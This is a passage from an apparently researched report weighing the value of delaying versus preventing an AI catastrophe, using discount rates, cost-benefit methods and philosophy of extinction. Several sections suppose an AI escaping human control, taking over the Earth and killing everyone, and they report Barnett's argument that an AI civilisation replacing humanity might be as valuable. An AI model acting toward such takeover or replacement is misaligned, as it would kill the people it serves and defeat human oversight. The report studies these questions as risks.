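Thorstad thinks the best way to defend the claim that reducing risk is enormously valuable is to assume that people are living through the "time of perils" described earlier, so the danger is temporary. This defense works only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny.

The following figures from *High risk, low reward* give the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. The unit is the value of one century like the present.

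| Length of the dangerous period | Risk then falls to 1% a century | Risk then falls to 0.1% | Risk then falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who face a 20% chance of dying each day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if she survives. The first should put great effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

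Thorstad then asks why the risk should fall. Carl Sagan hoped people would become wise enough to handle their technology, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom could make the world thousands of times safer. He considers greater international unity as an example. If a country with a twentieth of the world's people united with all the others, its government would have twenty times as many people to protect, so unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to it.

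Thorstad also doubts that economic growth would lower the risk of extinction. An early version of Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the people most worried about extinction blame new technology. The 2024 model described earlier ties the hazard to technology, which addresses part of this objection. With both versions, Thorstad also worries that governments may spend far less on safety than they should, because each country would rather leave the expense to others.

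Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these natural risks are only a tiny part of the danger. A superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would be very unlikely to leave colonists on Mars alone. Colonies many light-years apart might be safer, but people could not build them for many millennia, and Thorstad's figures require the danger to pass soon.

In a footnote, Thorstad says he lacks the space to discuss the possibility that AI itself could end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. This possibility matters a great deal to the value of delaying AI, because the delay would also postpone any safety AI might bring.

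### How small a chance of safety is enough

Thorstad's critics mostly accept his algebra but reject his assumption of constant risk. Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* starts from the 0.1% yearly chance of extinction assumed in the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds plausible, but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he finds much too low.

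A constant extinction rate is appropriate only if people are sure of it. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 37%. If each rate has an even chance of being right, the overall chance of surviving that long is about 18%, thousands of times higher than on Stern's rate alone.

Rendall adds that AI may be a transition risk. Superintelligence might be impossible, or people might survive its arrival. If they do, a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might suppress other dangers. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, he replied that the estimate was his subjective judgement.

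The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reaches a similar conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025). He supposes there is a 10% chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10% chance that people who avoid one catastrophe would reach it before another killed them. Together these reduce the value of avoiding the first catastrophe to a hundredth of what it would be if safety were certain to follow. But 1% of a billion years is still 10 million years, which is half a million times the twenty years in the running case.

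A commenter pointed out that this makes the case for reducing risk depend on a technology powerful enough to remove nearly every other danger, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible. Another commenter thought that spreading across several star systems would be enough.

Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that his critics were assigning convenient probabilities without new evidence. Anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as his example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, to which he would give a probability below 10^-100. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several strong claims: that the risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth of that or less, and that it will stay there for a million years or more without exception.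 Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10^-15.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad was also answering, said that the 1% in his own argument was only an illustration. He objected that Thorstad had dismissed the time of perils hypothesis merely because the arguments for it were "inconclusive", when even an unlikely hypothesis can dominate an expected value. He also finds the time of perils far more credible than eternal carols.

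Chappell is right about the logic, but the size of the probability matters. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion safe years adds a thousand years to the expected value of prevention, which is more than the entire future in Thorstad's 20% case, while a chance of 10^-15 adds about half a minute. Thorstad can fairly ask for evidence before accepting 1%, but several specific routes to safety have been proposed, and it is hard to justify near-certainty that they will all fail. Someone who gives them even a one-in-a-million chance of success should value prevention at more than fifty times the delay.

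### When safety could arrive during the wait

In Thorstad's simple model, humanity can never become safe, while Bostrom's comparison assumes that people who avoid failure get the whole future. An intermediate case is more realistic. The following example is this report's own, and its rates are illustrative.

Suppose each year carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of reaching lasting safety, and whichever happens first is permanent. Because the rates are equal, humanity has a 50% chance of reaching safety. Now suppose a treaty removes the danger for twenty years while work towards safety continues at the same rate. The chance of reaching safety during those years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. In the other 82% of cases, the danger returns and the chance of reaching safety is again 50%. The overall chance of reaching safety is therefore 18% plus half of 82%, or 59%.

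In this example, the treaty gives people twenty more years in which they might succeed at safety research without the risk of dying first, though it doesn't make them any better at it. The eventual probability of catastrophe falls from 50% to 41%, so this isn't a pure postponement. If safety would bring a billion good years, the nine-percentage-point reduction is worth about 90 million of them, and the twenty years themselves hardly matter.

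The result depends on what else the treaty stops.

| What happens during the twenty years | Chance of eventually reaching safety |
|---|---|
| No treaty | 50% |
| The danger stops and safety work continues | 59% |
| The danger stops and safety work proceeds at half speed | 55% |
| Both stop | 50% |
| Both stop, but a 0.1% yearly danger from other causes remains | 49% |

Someone who thinks international agreements or slow research on today's models could bring lasting safety should expect a result like 59%. If only advanced AI could make people safe, stopping it would also stop progress towards safety, and the delay would leave the chance at 50% or slightly lower.

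Even very slow progress toward safety would make the delay valuable. If the yearly chance of reaching safety were 0.01% instead of 1%, and the danger stayed at 1%, twenty years without the danger would raise the eventual chance of safety by only 0.2 percentage points. On the total view, that increase would still be worth about two million years.

The running case changes in the same way if people can reach safety. Suppose the catastrophe comes on its date unless they reach safety first, and they have a 1% chance of doing so each year. Their chance of reaching safety in time is about 10% if the catastrophe is due in year 10, and 26% if it is due in year 30.

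### Later events that cancel the effect

Saving humanity once doesn't guarantee that the effect will last. Tarsney (2020), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with giving it to people in extreme poverty. Later events, which he calls exogenous nullifying events, could cancel the effect of reducing the risk. A negative one is a later catastrophe that destroys the saved civilisation. A positive one would have replaced humanity if it had died out, such as the evolution of another intelligent species or the arrival of a civilisation from elsewhere.

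If the yearly chance of such an event is 1 in 10,000, the effect of saving humanity lasts 10,000 years on average instead of a billion. If all those years are equally good, the twenty-year delay in the running case is worth 0.2% as much as prevention. The delay keeps almost all its value, because a cancelling event is unlikely to happen in that time.

Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so that each later century is worth more. According to Thorstad, reducing existential risk then has the higher expected value if the rate of cancelling events is below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad slows the expansion by having each new colony mature for a thousand years before it sends out settlers, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the distant future looks robust for people who simply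 maximise expected value, but may depend on tiny probabilities of astronomical rewards.

### Populations that shrink or never recover

The calculations for the distant future also assume that many people will live in it. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world's birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman and only another twenty to thirty billion people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Prevention in year 10 would then save roughly two trillion life-years, and the delay would be worth about a tenth as much. With so few people to come, the total view's conclusion is much closer to a presentist's.

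Chappell doubts that anyone can extend today's population models past the invention of artificial wombs. Thorstad accepts that populations of digital minds could behave differently, particularly if their designers programmed them to value expansion.

Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, ask whether preventing extinction deserves priority over preventing smaller disasters. They divide the percentage of future lives lost to a disaster by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, both are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a disaster killed 10% of people and the population later recovered, less than 10% of future lives would be lost, so the ratio would be below 1. (Their online summary gives a ratio above 1 for this case, which contradicts their definition.) Without any recovery, the ratio would be 1, as for extinction.

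They find that standard population models don't guarantee a recovery. If a pandemic kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact, only one of their three models clearly predicts that the population will return to its old path. That model is the Malthusian one, in which people have more children when each person has more resources. If an asteroid destroys people, equipment and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three predicts a recovery, because the survivors live in a smaller economy with the same incentives to have children.

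This affects how to weigh the harm a delay might cause. Suppose enforcing a ban on AI led to a war that killed a tenth of humanity, and the population never caught up. If humanity would otherwise have been safe, the war would lose as many future lives as raising the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. In the running case, the loss would be much smaller, because everyone dies in year 30 anyway.

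### If AI successors count

All these calculations assume that nothing valuable follows the catastrophe. That would be a safe assumption for an asteroid that wiped out all complex life, but an AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation. Barnett argues that the total view must count the welfare of those AIs if they can feel or have preferences that matter. The universe might then contain as much value as it would with people in it. He thinks the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species, which an impartial utilitarian would not share.

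Barnett doesn't deny that the deaths would be terrible for the people killed, but he compares AIs replacing humans to one generation replacing the last, when everyone also dies and others carry on. Critics answer that children share their parents' genes and culture, and so inherit much of what their parents cared about, while AIs may care about entirely different things. They add that nobody knows whether AIs will be conscious, or whether pursuing a goal is enough to give a machine interests that count. Barnett replies that, given this uncertainty, an AI civilisation could be better than a human one as well as worse.

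Even if we don't know whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one, the two may differ in value, and on this scale a small difference could make preventing the takeover very good or very bad. Suppose the AI civilisation would last a billion years and be worth 99% as much as the human one. Preventing the takeover would then be worth 10 million years of human civilisation. If the AI civilisation were worth 101% as much, prevention would do harm on the same scale. The critics have good reasons to expect less value from an AI that killed everyone, but those reasons concern its consciousness and goals, and its species alone would not matter on the total view.

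The value of the delay would change too. If the AI civilisation had a fixed end date and were exactly as good as the human one, moving the takeover from year 10 to year 30 would add twenty years of human civilisation and remove twenty years of AI civilisation, for a net gain of zero. If the AIs would quickly fill the supercluster with happy minds, the delay would be an enormous loss. The delay keeps its full value of 186 billion life-years only if nothing of value follows the catastrophe, as in the running case.

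## Using discount rates and government cost-benefit methods

The delay is worth nearly half as much as prevention to a presentist, but only a tiny fraction as much on the total view. Governments usually value it somewhere in between, because they count people who haven't been born yet but discount later benefits.

### The delay as a share of prevention

Suppose every year of civilisation is equally good and the discount rate is always ρ. An endless future is then worth 1/ρ present years, which is only 33 years if the rate is 3%. Prevention saves everything after year 10. The delay saves the same thing except for everything after year 30, and that missing part is worth e^(−20ρ) as much because it starts twenty years later. In general, postponing a total loss by *d* years is worth this share of preventing it:

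1 − e^(−ρ*d*)

For a delay of 20 years, the share is 45% at a rate of 3%, 26% at 1.5% and 2% at 0.1%. The share approaches zero as the rate does, and zero is also the share under the total view when the future is very long. At 3%, the share is almost the same as the 46% under the presentist view. The choice of ρ can therefore move the share most of the way from one view's figure to the other's, with no change in beliefs about AI.

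Discounting resembles presentism because, if 2.5% of people die each year, a presentist's stake in later years shrinks just as it would under a 2.5% discount rate. The formula therefore gives the same 39% as the earlier calculation with a constant death rate. The results differ when the catastrophe is distant. At a 3% discount rate, moving it from year 100 to year 120 is still worth 45% as much as preventing it, whereas a presentist gives that delay almost no value.

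### What goes into the rate

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that grew out of the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, in 1928:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and δ is pure time preference. Many governments add a term for the chance that there will be no future. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the British finance ministry's guidance for officials, uses 2% for growing wealth, 1% for catastrophic risk and 0.5% for pure time preference, totalling 3.5%.

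The 2% is included because money does less good for richer people. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and with η equal to 1 an extra pound then does half as much good as it does now. A year of life doesn't lose value in this way, so the Treasury discounts effects on health and life at 1.5%, without the 2%. The 1.5% rate is a better starting point for Ana's twenty years.

Philosophers Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, note that the Stern Review's allowance for catastrophe, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, is large enough to make a person more likely to die in a human extinction than in a car crash. They say that the discount rate should include only background risk, and that any risk the decision itself affects should be counted separately. In the running case, the catastrophe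 already removes every year after year 30, so including AI risk in the discount rate would count it twice. The case has no other dangers, so the allowance should be zero.

| Yearly rate | What it includes | Delay as a share of prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | The Treasury's full rate | 50% |
| 1.5% | Its rate for health and life | 26% |
| 0.5% | Its pure time preference alone | 10% |
| 0.1% | Stern's chance of extinction alone | 2% |

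A discount rate that falls over time gives more weight to the distant future. The Treasury asks officials to test very long projects without pure time preference, using a rate that starts at 3% and falls in steps to 0.86% after 300 years. On that schedule, the delay is worth 38% as much as prevention, compared with 45% at a constant 3%.

Governments also change their discount rates. In the United States, the Biden administration replaced rates of 3% and 7% with a single rate of 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration restored the old rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. At 2%, the delay is worth 33% as much as prevention, and at 7% it is worth 75%. In Britain, the Treasury plans to cut its standard rate to 3%, WDEZ reported in September 2026.

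The British cut follows an independent review by two economists, Freeman and Groom (2026). Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* recommended the 3% rate, and a special rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects such as pandemic preparedness. The lower rate reflects that these projects help most when society is in trouble, and that money does more good when people are poor.

Delaying an AI catastrophe also resembles insurance, except that extinction leaves no impoverished survivors for the money to help. For the largest and most complex projects, Freeman and Groom advise officials to work out the effects on welfare directly rather than rely on any standard discount rate. A policy that determines whether everyone lives for another twenty years surely belongs in that group.

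### The value of a statistical life

Discounting compares some years with others, but comparing them with money requires a price. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure measures how people trade money against small changes in their own risk, not what they would pay to escape certain death or accept in return for dying.

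In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley say governments should base their catastrophe policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis of this kind, which they argue already justifies spending much more to reduce catastrophic risk. They think democratic governments can't adopt arguments that appeal to the distant future, because those arguments would justify reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

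The economist Charles Jones values the roughly 40 years that a typical American has left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year without discounting. In the running case, the delay gives people alive today an average of 16.3 more years, which would be worth about $4.1 million per person. The world total would be $34 quadrillion, more than a thousand times the $25 trillion implied by GiveWell's price for a day of life. This total applies the American value to everyone, though much of the world is far poorer and could not pay that much.

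Even Americans could not pay $4.1 million each. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) puts average American consumption at about $56,000 a year, which comes to $2.2 million over 40 years. A person can pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk without giving up much, but each further payment means giving up something more important. The price per unit of risk implied by people's small decisions therefore can't hold all the way up to certain death.

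Other differences suggest that the figure is too low for a catastrophe that kills everyone. When Ana decides how much to pay for a safer car, she assumes that her family and country will outlive her. Her answer doesn't include what she would pay to keep everyone else alive, or the value of later generations. The money she saves by refusing a safety measure is also worth less to her if nobody will be left to inherit it.

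The method works better for small changes. If a year of life is worth $250,000 and the risk from AI is 10%, the one-day delay considered earlier is worth about $68 to an American, which most could afford.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones started from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so he asked how much spending on AI safety similar reasoning would justify.

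In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety for one period, usually ten years. The catastrophe then either happens or never does. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three quantities: how much the risk responds to spending, how large the risk is, and how valuable the rest of a person's life is compared with a year's consumption. Suppose spending 1% more on safety cuts the risk by 0.01%, the risk is 1%, and the rest of life is worth 180 years of consumption. The best ratio is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

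The full model gives a much larger answer. Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. He discounts at 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people cared about one future generation the size of the present population, the best policy would be to spend 29.5%.

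Nobody knows the right values for these quantities, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The risk, for example, ranged from 0% to 2%. With no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, that share rose to 86.5%.

In a third of the original runs, the best amount to spend was nothing, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. In the main case, the best amount would fall to zero if safety spending were only a fifth as effective. Jones has a firm basis for the value of life, but not for how well safety spending works, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars removes.

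Jones values a reduction in risk but doesn't directly value delay, since the catastrophe in his model can't be postponed. In a version where the danger comes after twenty years instead of ten, the best level of spending falls to 10.2% of GDP a year, mainly because people have longer to spend. He doesn't ask what the extra ten years are worth.

We can still use his price for life to value a pure postponement. A 40-year-old with 40 years left would lose 30 years of life to a catastrophe in year 10, and 10 years to a catastrophe in year 30. If the catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, then before discounting, postponing it from year 10 to year 30 is worth $50,000 to her, and preventing it is worth $75,000.

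### How much risk to accept for growth

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* explains the paper for non-economists and extends it.

In the simplest version, people can run AI for as long as they like. While it runs, consumption grows quickly and each year brings some chance of extinction. When they switch it off, growth stops. They should switch it off once a year of life is worth *g*/*h* times a year's consumption, where *g* is the growth rate and *h* is the yearly risk. Surveys put the value of a year of life in the United States at about six times average consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should run it until that multiple reaches ten. If the yearly risk is 2%, the limit is five, which is below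 the current multiple of six, so they should never switch it on.

How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, people should run the AI for 40 years, at a total risk of 33%. With a more curved function that economists often use, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. On that function, if a year of life today is worth 6 units, no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. People who would otherwise stay at today's standard of living should therefore not accept more than a 14% chance of death in exchange for unlimited wealth.

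Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can, because extra years don't lose value as extra consumption does. Suppose AI halves a yearly death rate of 1%, and people discount their own future at 1% a year. The value of a remaining life, measured in present years, is one divided by the sum of the two rates, so it rises from 50 to about 67. Today's life is worth three-quarters of the longer one, so people could accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for the extra years alone. This is why Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

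Jones doesn't put a value on delay in this paper either. In the model, people choose how long to run the AI or, in a fuller version, whether to launch it permanently or not at all. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year while the AI is off, which makes running it less attractive. In one case, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden also adds a pause before launch, during which safety research reduces the yearly risk. If AI would bring 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk, the effect of a six-month pause that cut the risk to 0.95% or 0.9% would range from a loss of about 0.4% of the discounted value of the future to a gain of 3.27%. Pausing did best when utility was not very curved and the discount rate was low, since people then had more to gain from running AI safely for a long time.

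When Houlden let people choose the length of the pause, the best choice was often not to pause at all. But according to an August 2025 correction to the post, a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was best. All these pauses make AI safer, so Houlden doesn't calculate the value of one that leaves the risk unchanged.

### Is it fair to care less about later people?

Most of the dispute about discount rates concerns δ, the rate of pure time preference. Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", but he kept it in his mathematics because people do prefer to have things sooner. The research group CETEx told the British reviewers to set δ to zero, arguing that favouring present generations over later ones is hard to justify morally. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5%. For projects that affect later generations, they also want officials to publish the undiscounted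 benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

Ord objects that pure time preference can make progress look good even when it shortens humanity's future, which he calls "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". In his five-year example, a jump ahead that also brings the end forward lowers the total value from 15 to 14. But if each year counts for 10% less than the one before, the total rises from 11.4 to 11.6, so the jump looks like an improvement even though people have lost a year and only gained the good years sooner.

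Beard and Kaczmarek defend pure time preference without claiming that later welfare is worth less in itself. They compare it to a parent's special concern for her own child, which doesn't imply that other children matter less. Their main argument is that people can help those who live after them but not those who lived before them. People alive now can therefore get help only from each other, while later people can get it from us and from their own contemporaries.

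To illustrate this, Beard and Kaczmarek imagine miners trapped in two shafts, joined by a one-way tunnel from the first to the second. An uninjured miner in the first shaft can save one person in either. They think she should favour those in her own shaft, because nobody in the second shaft can reach them.

The argument depends on later people being able to help themselves. In the running case, nobody born after year 10 can stop the catastrophe in year 30. If only people alive now could prevent it, later people would be like miners in the second shaft with no rescuers of their own. Beard and Kaczmarek discuss a similar objection, in which people can avert either a small catastrophe soon or a larger one later. They reply that later generations will nearly always have some chance of averting the later one themselves. That is plausible for most dangers but much less so for an AI that has already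 escaped human control.

They also draw on an argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose the first generation can make an investment that pays a small return to every later generation forever. Without pure time preference, almost any sacrifice by the first generation is justified, because infinitely many people benefit. Arrow thought this was far too much to require of them. His argument is a good reason to limit what one generation must give up for the rest, but that limit doesn't have to be an annual discount on everyone's welfare.

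Others defend a preference for nearer people by appealing to relationships. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, suggests that the present generation as a whole may care more about the next one because its members are our children, while later generations are more distant relatives. That would support caring more about Ben than about people in the year 3000. But as Mogensen recognises, this argument depends on distance in the family tree rather than distance in time.

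Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, goes further and argues that nearness in time always strengthens the duty to save someone. In his example, Betty can stop a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 in seventy years, and he thinks her duty to the first group is stronger.

Beard and Kaczmarek also argue that later people will probably be richer, so fairness allows us to give them less weight. They accept that an approaching catastrophe could reverse this. In the running case, Ben dies at 18 and Ana at 60, so a concern for equality would give his years more weight than hers.

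Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that pure time preference probably doesn't weaken the case for reducing existential risk. They argue that it greatly reduces the importance of making a distant future slightly better, but has only a small effect on the importance of there being a future at all. That may be right when reducing the risk is compared with some other project for the distant future, but the size of the preference matters a great deal when preventing a catastrophe is compared with delaying it. At 0.5% a year, prevention is worth about ten times as much as a twenty-year delay, but at 3% it is worth only about twice as much.

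## Reasons to want a later end that are not sums of welfare

Humanity will die out some day even if AI never harms anyone. In about five billion years the Sun will engulf the Earth, and eventually the universe will be too cold and dark for life. So even before AI made the question urgent, philosophers asked why a later end should be better than an earlier one. Several of their answers don't depend on adding up how well people's lives go. Some of these answers support a delay of twenty years, while others support only survival with no foreseeable end.

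### Whether the date matters

In *On becoming extinct* (2002), Lenman argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears, but that people reasonably want successors who will think about them and their work, much as many want children. This wish comes from a person's own place in the chain of generations, and other considerations can override it. Lenman thinks it would be wrong to satisfy it by creating many people who are sure to suffer.

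Handfield's *A good exit* turns this into a simple model. Each generation has private goods, which it produces and enjoys itself, and shared goods, which it gets when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose each generation gets 10 units of private goods, plus 2 units of shared goods if another generation follows. Three generations would get 12, 12 and 10, while four would get 12, 12, 12 and 10. Whenever the end comes, one generation is last and misses the 2 units. That is why Lenman thinks the timing of this misfortune makes "no very obvious difference" from an impersonal point of view.

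The third generation still has a reason to want a fourth, because the third gains 2 units if the fourth exists. The fourth, like Ben, loses nothing by being created. Handfield concludes that reasons of this kind always favour a later end and are strongest for whoever would otherwise be last.

They can also conflict with what is best overall. If the fourth generation's private goods were −10 instead of 10, the third generation would still gain its 2 units by creating it, but the world would be worse. Handfield thinks humanity will almost certainly face this conflict if it lasts long enough, because the Sun or the cooling universe will eventually make all later lives miserable. An earlier end would then be impartially better, though the people alive might be unwilling to see it.

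None of this counts against the delay in the running case, where the extra years are ordinary. The delay mostly gives the same people more time rather than passing the misfortune of being last to others, because about 60% of the people who would die in year 30 are already alive today. Lenman's indifference also leaves out the good lives that the delay adds, which count in full on the total view no matter who comes last.

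Handfield finds it plausible that a longer individual life could be better in itself, even if it contained no more welfare. If Mozart and Haydn achieved equally much, Haydn's longer life may still seem better. But Handfield sees no such advantage in a longer history for a species. He imagines one humanity with about the population of New York that lasts a short time, and another with about the population of Swindon that lasts much longer. If both contain the same number of equally good lives, he has no preference between them.

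Lenman explains this by arguing that humanity's history, unlike an individual life, has no recognised stages. Whether today will seem to have been humanity's childhood or its old age depends on whether people survive for countless millennia or die out tomorrow. If he and Handfield are right, the twenty years matter because of what people do in them, not because they make human history longer.

### Having people come after you

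*The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012) gives successors a much larger role in ordinary life. By "afterlife" Scheffler means the survival of other people after one's own death. Suppose Ana will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after she dies. Scheffler thinks few people in her position would be indifferent. A cancer researcher would lose much of the reason to continue, because a cure may be decades away and even an immediate one would help people only briefly. Much political reform and construction would also seem less worthwhile, and Ana would probably be less keen to have children who would die within a month of her death.

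Part of her dismay would be about the early deaths of people she loves. To set those deaths aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody has to die early. James imagines widespread apathy and despair, which Scheffler finds plausible. Yet everyone alive today will be dead before very long, and world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. He infers that, in some respects, the birth of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival.

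The delay gives successors to people who die of other causes between year 10 and year 30, but not to Ana, who dies with everyone else in either case. It raises the share of people alive today who leave others behind from about 8% to about 30%. If Ana's grandfather dies in year 4, humanity outlives him by 26 years instead of 6.

A twenty-year delay also helps projects that take decades rather than centuries. If the catastrophe moved from year 10 to year 30, a cancer treatment ready in year 5 would help patients for 25 years instead of 5. A treatment ready in year 15 would help nobody without the delay.

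It is unclear how long humanity must outlast a person to give her what Scheffler describes. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Mark Johnston warns against requiring too much. If a life can have value only when later people also live valuable lives, then the last people's lives have no value, because they have no successors. Then their parents' lives have no value either, and so on back to the first humans. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which always needs new investors to pay the earlier ones. Since humanity must end some day, neither preventing nor delaying an AI catastrophe could meet this requirement. Johnston himself thinks friendship, music, food and play are good whether or not anybody comes later.

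Handfield adopts a more modest requirement: other people must continue one's projects for a substantial but limited time. If 75 years were enough, the twenty-year delay would fall well short for most people. But a postponement to year 150 would serve Ana as well as permanent prevention, because she would probably die of old age around year 48, and the 75 years would then end around year 123.

Johnston also doubts that successors matter more to people than their own survival. He argues that people need oxygen to value anything, but oxygen isn't more important to them than their families. Scheffler anticipates this and replies that people, unlike oxygen, also matter to us in their own right. Johnston thinks a fair test would make someone choose between the two, for instance by letting her save everyone she loves only if humanity goes extinct after they have died naturally. Once he adjusts the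 example so that the choice doesn't depend on how many people are saved, he doesn't know what he would choose.

The running case doesn't require that choice, because the delay gives Ana and the people she loves more time without depriving anyone of successors. If Scheffler is right about what matters most, prevention is worth more relative to the delay, but the delay is still worth having.

### Living with a known date

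The twenty years might be worse than ordinary ones if people knew when the end would come. Scheffler suggests that the loss of a human future could spoil even reading, music and good meals. One objection is that people who grew up with this knowledge, as Ben would, having been born in year 12, would be used to it, just as everyone is used to the prospect of dying. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, and thinks such people might never have confidence in the value of what they do. He admits that all these reactions are conjecture, and nobody can check them by experiment.

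Timmerman is more hopeful in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*. He argues that most people aim mainly to affect people who already exist. In one example, Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a single evening's exhibition when she learns that there will be no future generations. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so he doesn't think she should consider it less worthwhile. People who lose a long-term project might also find something equally good to do. He compares them to a family who plan a holiday around the Louvre, find that it has burned down, and have a better holiday than they expected. The family can regret losing the Louvre without being worse off overall.

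But Timmerman asks how people ought to react, and he assumes society doesn't collapse. The value of the twenty years depends on how people would react. If enough of them stopped working, even people with no long-term projects would suffer.

The effect on the delay's value depends partly on whether people would know about the catastrophe without the delay. Suppose knowing makes a year of life 30% worse. The table gives the gain to someone like Ana, who lives through all thirty years.

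| What people know | Gain from the delay, in good years |
|---|---|
| Nobody learns the date | 20 |
| Everyone knows from today, with or without the delay | 14 |
| Everyone knows either way, but it spoils only the last ten years | 20 |
| Everyone knows from today, but only if there is a delay | 11 |

If everyone would know the date of the catastrophe anyway, the delay is good for Ana as long as life remains worth living. If people learn the date only because of the delay, it stops being good for her once knowing makes life two-thirds worse, because thirty such years are worth no more than ten happy ones. People could find out this way if a public campaign for a delay convinced everyone that the catastrophe was coming.

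Knowing the date could also reduce the number of births, as Scheffler's remark about children suggests. If people had half as many children from today on, with or without the delay, the delay's value on the total view would fall from 186 billion life-years to about 160 billion, while the presentist figure would stay at 135 billion. Both figures would be lower if life also became gloomier.

### What twenty years could finish

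In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes unfinished long-term endeavours. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) develops the idea by distinguishing perpetuation-value from progress-value. Art has perpetuation-value because it is good for people to keep making it, though the work has no point of completion. Science also has progress-value because people can get closer to its goal, the systematic understanding of nature.

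Knutzen thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would interrupt projects of this kind. This reason applies even if finishing them makes nobody happier, and even if adding happy people doesn't improve the world. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in a victory they never see. Only some goals give us a reason to keep humanity going. Feeding the hungry may be more urgent than learning whether there is intelligent life elsewhere, but it is only a reason to treat people well if they exist.

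On this view, the value of a delay doesn't grow steadily with its length. If physicists needed until year 25 to find a unified theory of the physical forces, the twenty extra years would let them finish, just as prevention would. If they needed until year 35, they would get closer but not finish. Completing science as a whole will almost certainly take much longer than thirty years, so most of the value of its progress depends on preventing the catastrophe. A ban on advanced AI might also slow research, so that twenty years would produce less progress than usual.

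Some people may doubt that an achievement can matter apart from its effect on anyone's welfare. Knutzen gives the example of a human chain of lights that forms a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. Making the pattern seems pointless. Knutzen answers that science is different because understanding nature is worthwhile in itself and people find meaning in contributing to it. This answer is reasonable, but it is harder to apply to knowledge that the last scientists gain the day before everyone dies, because they would have it for only a day and no one would ever build on it.

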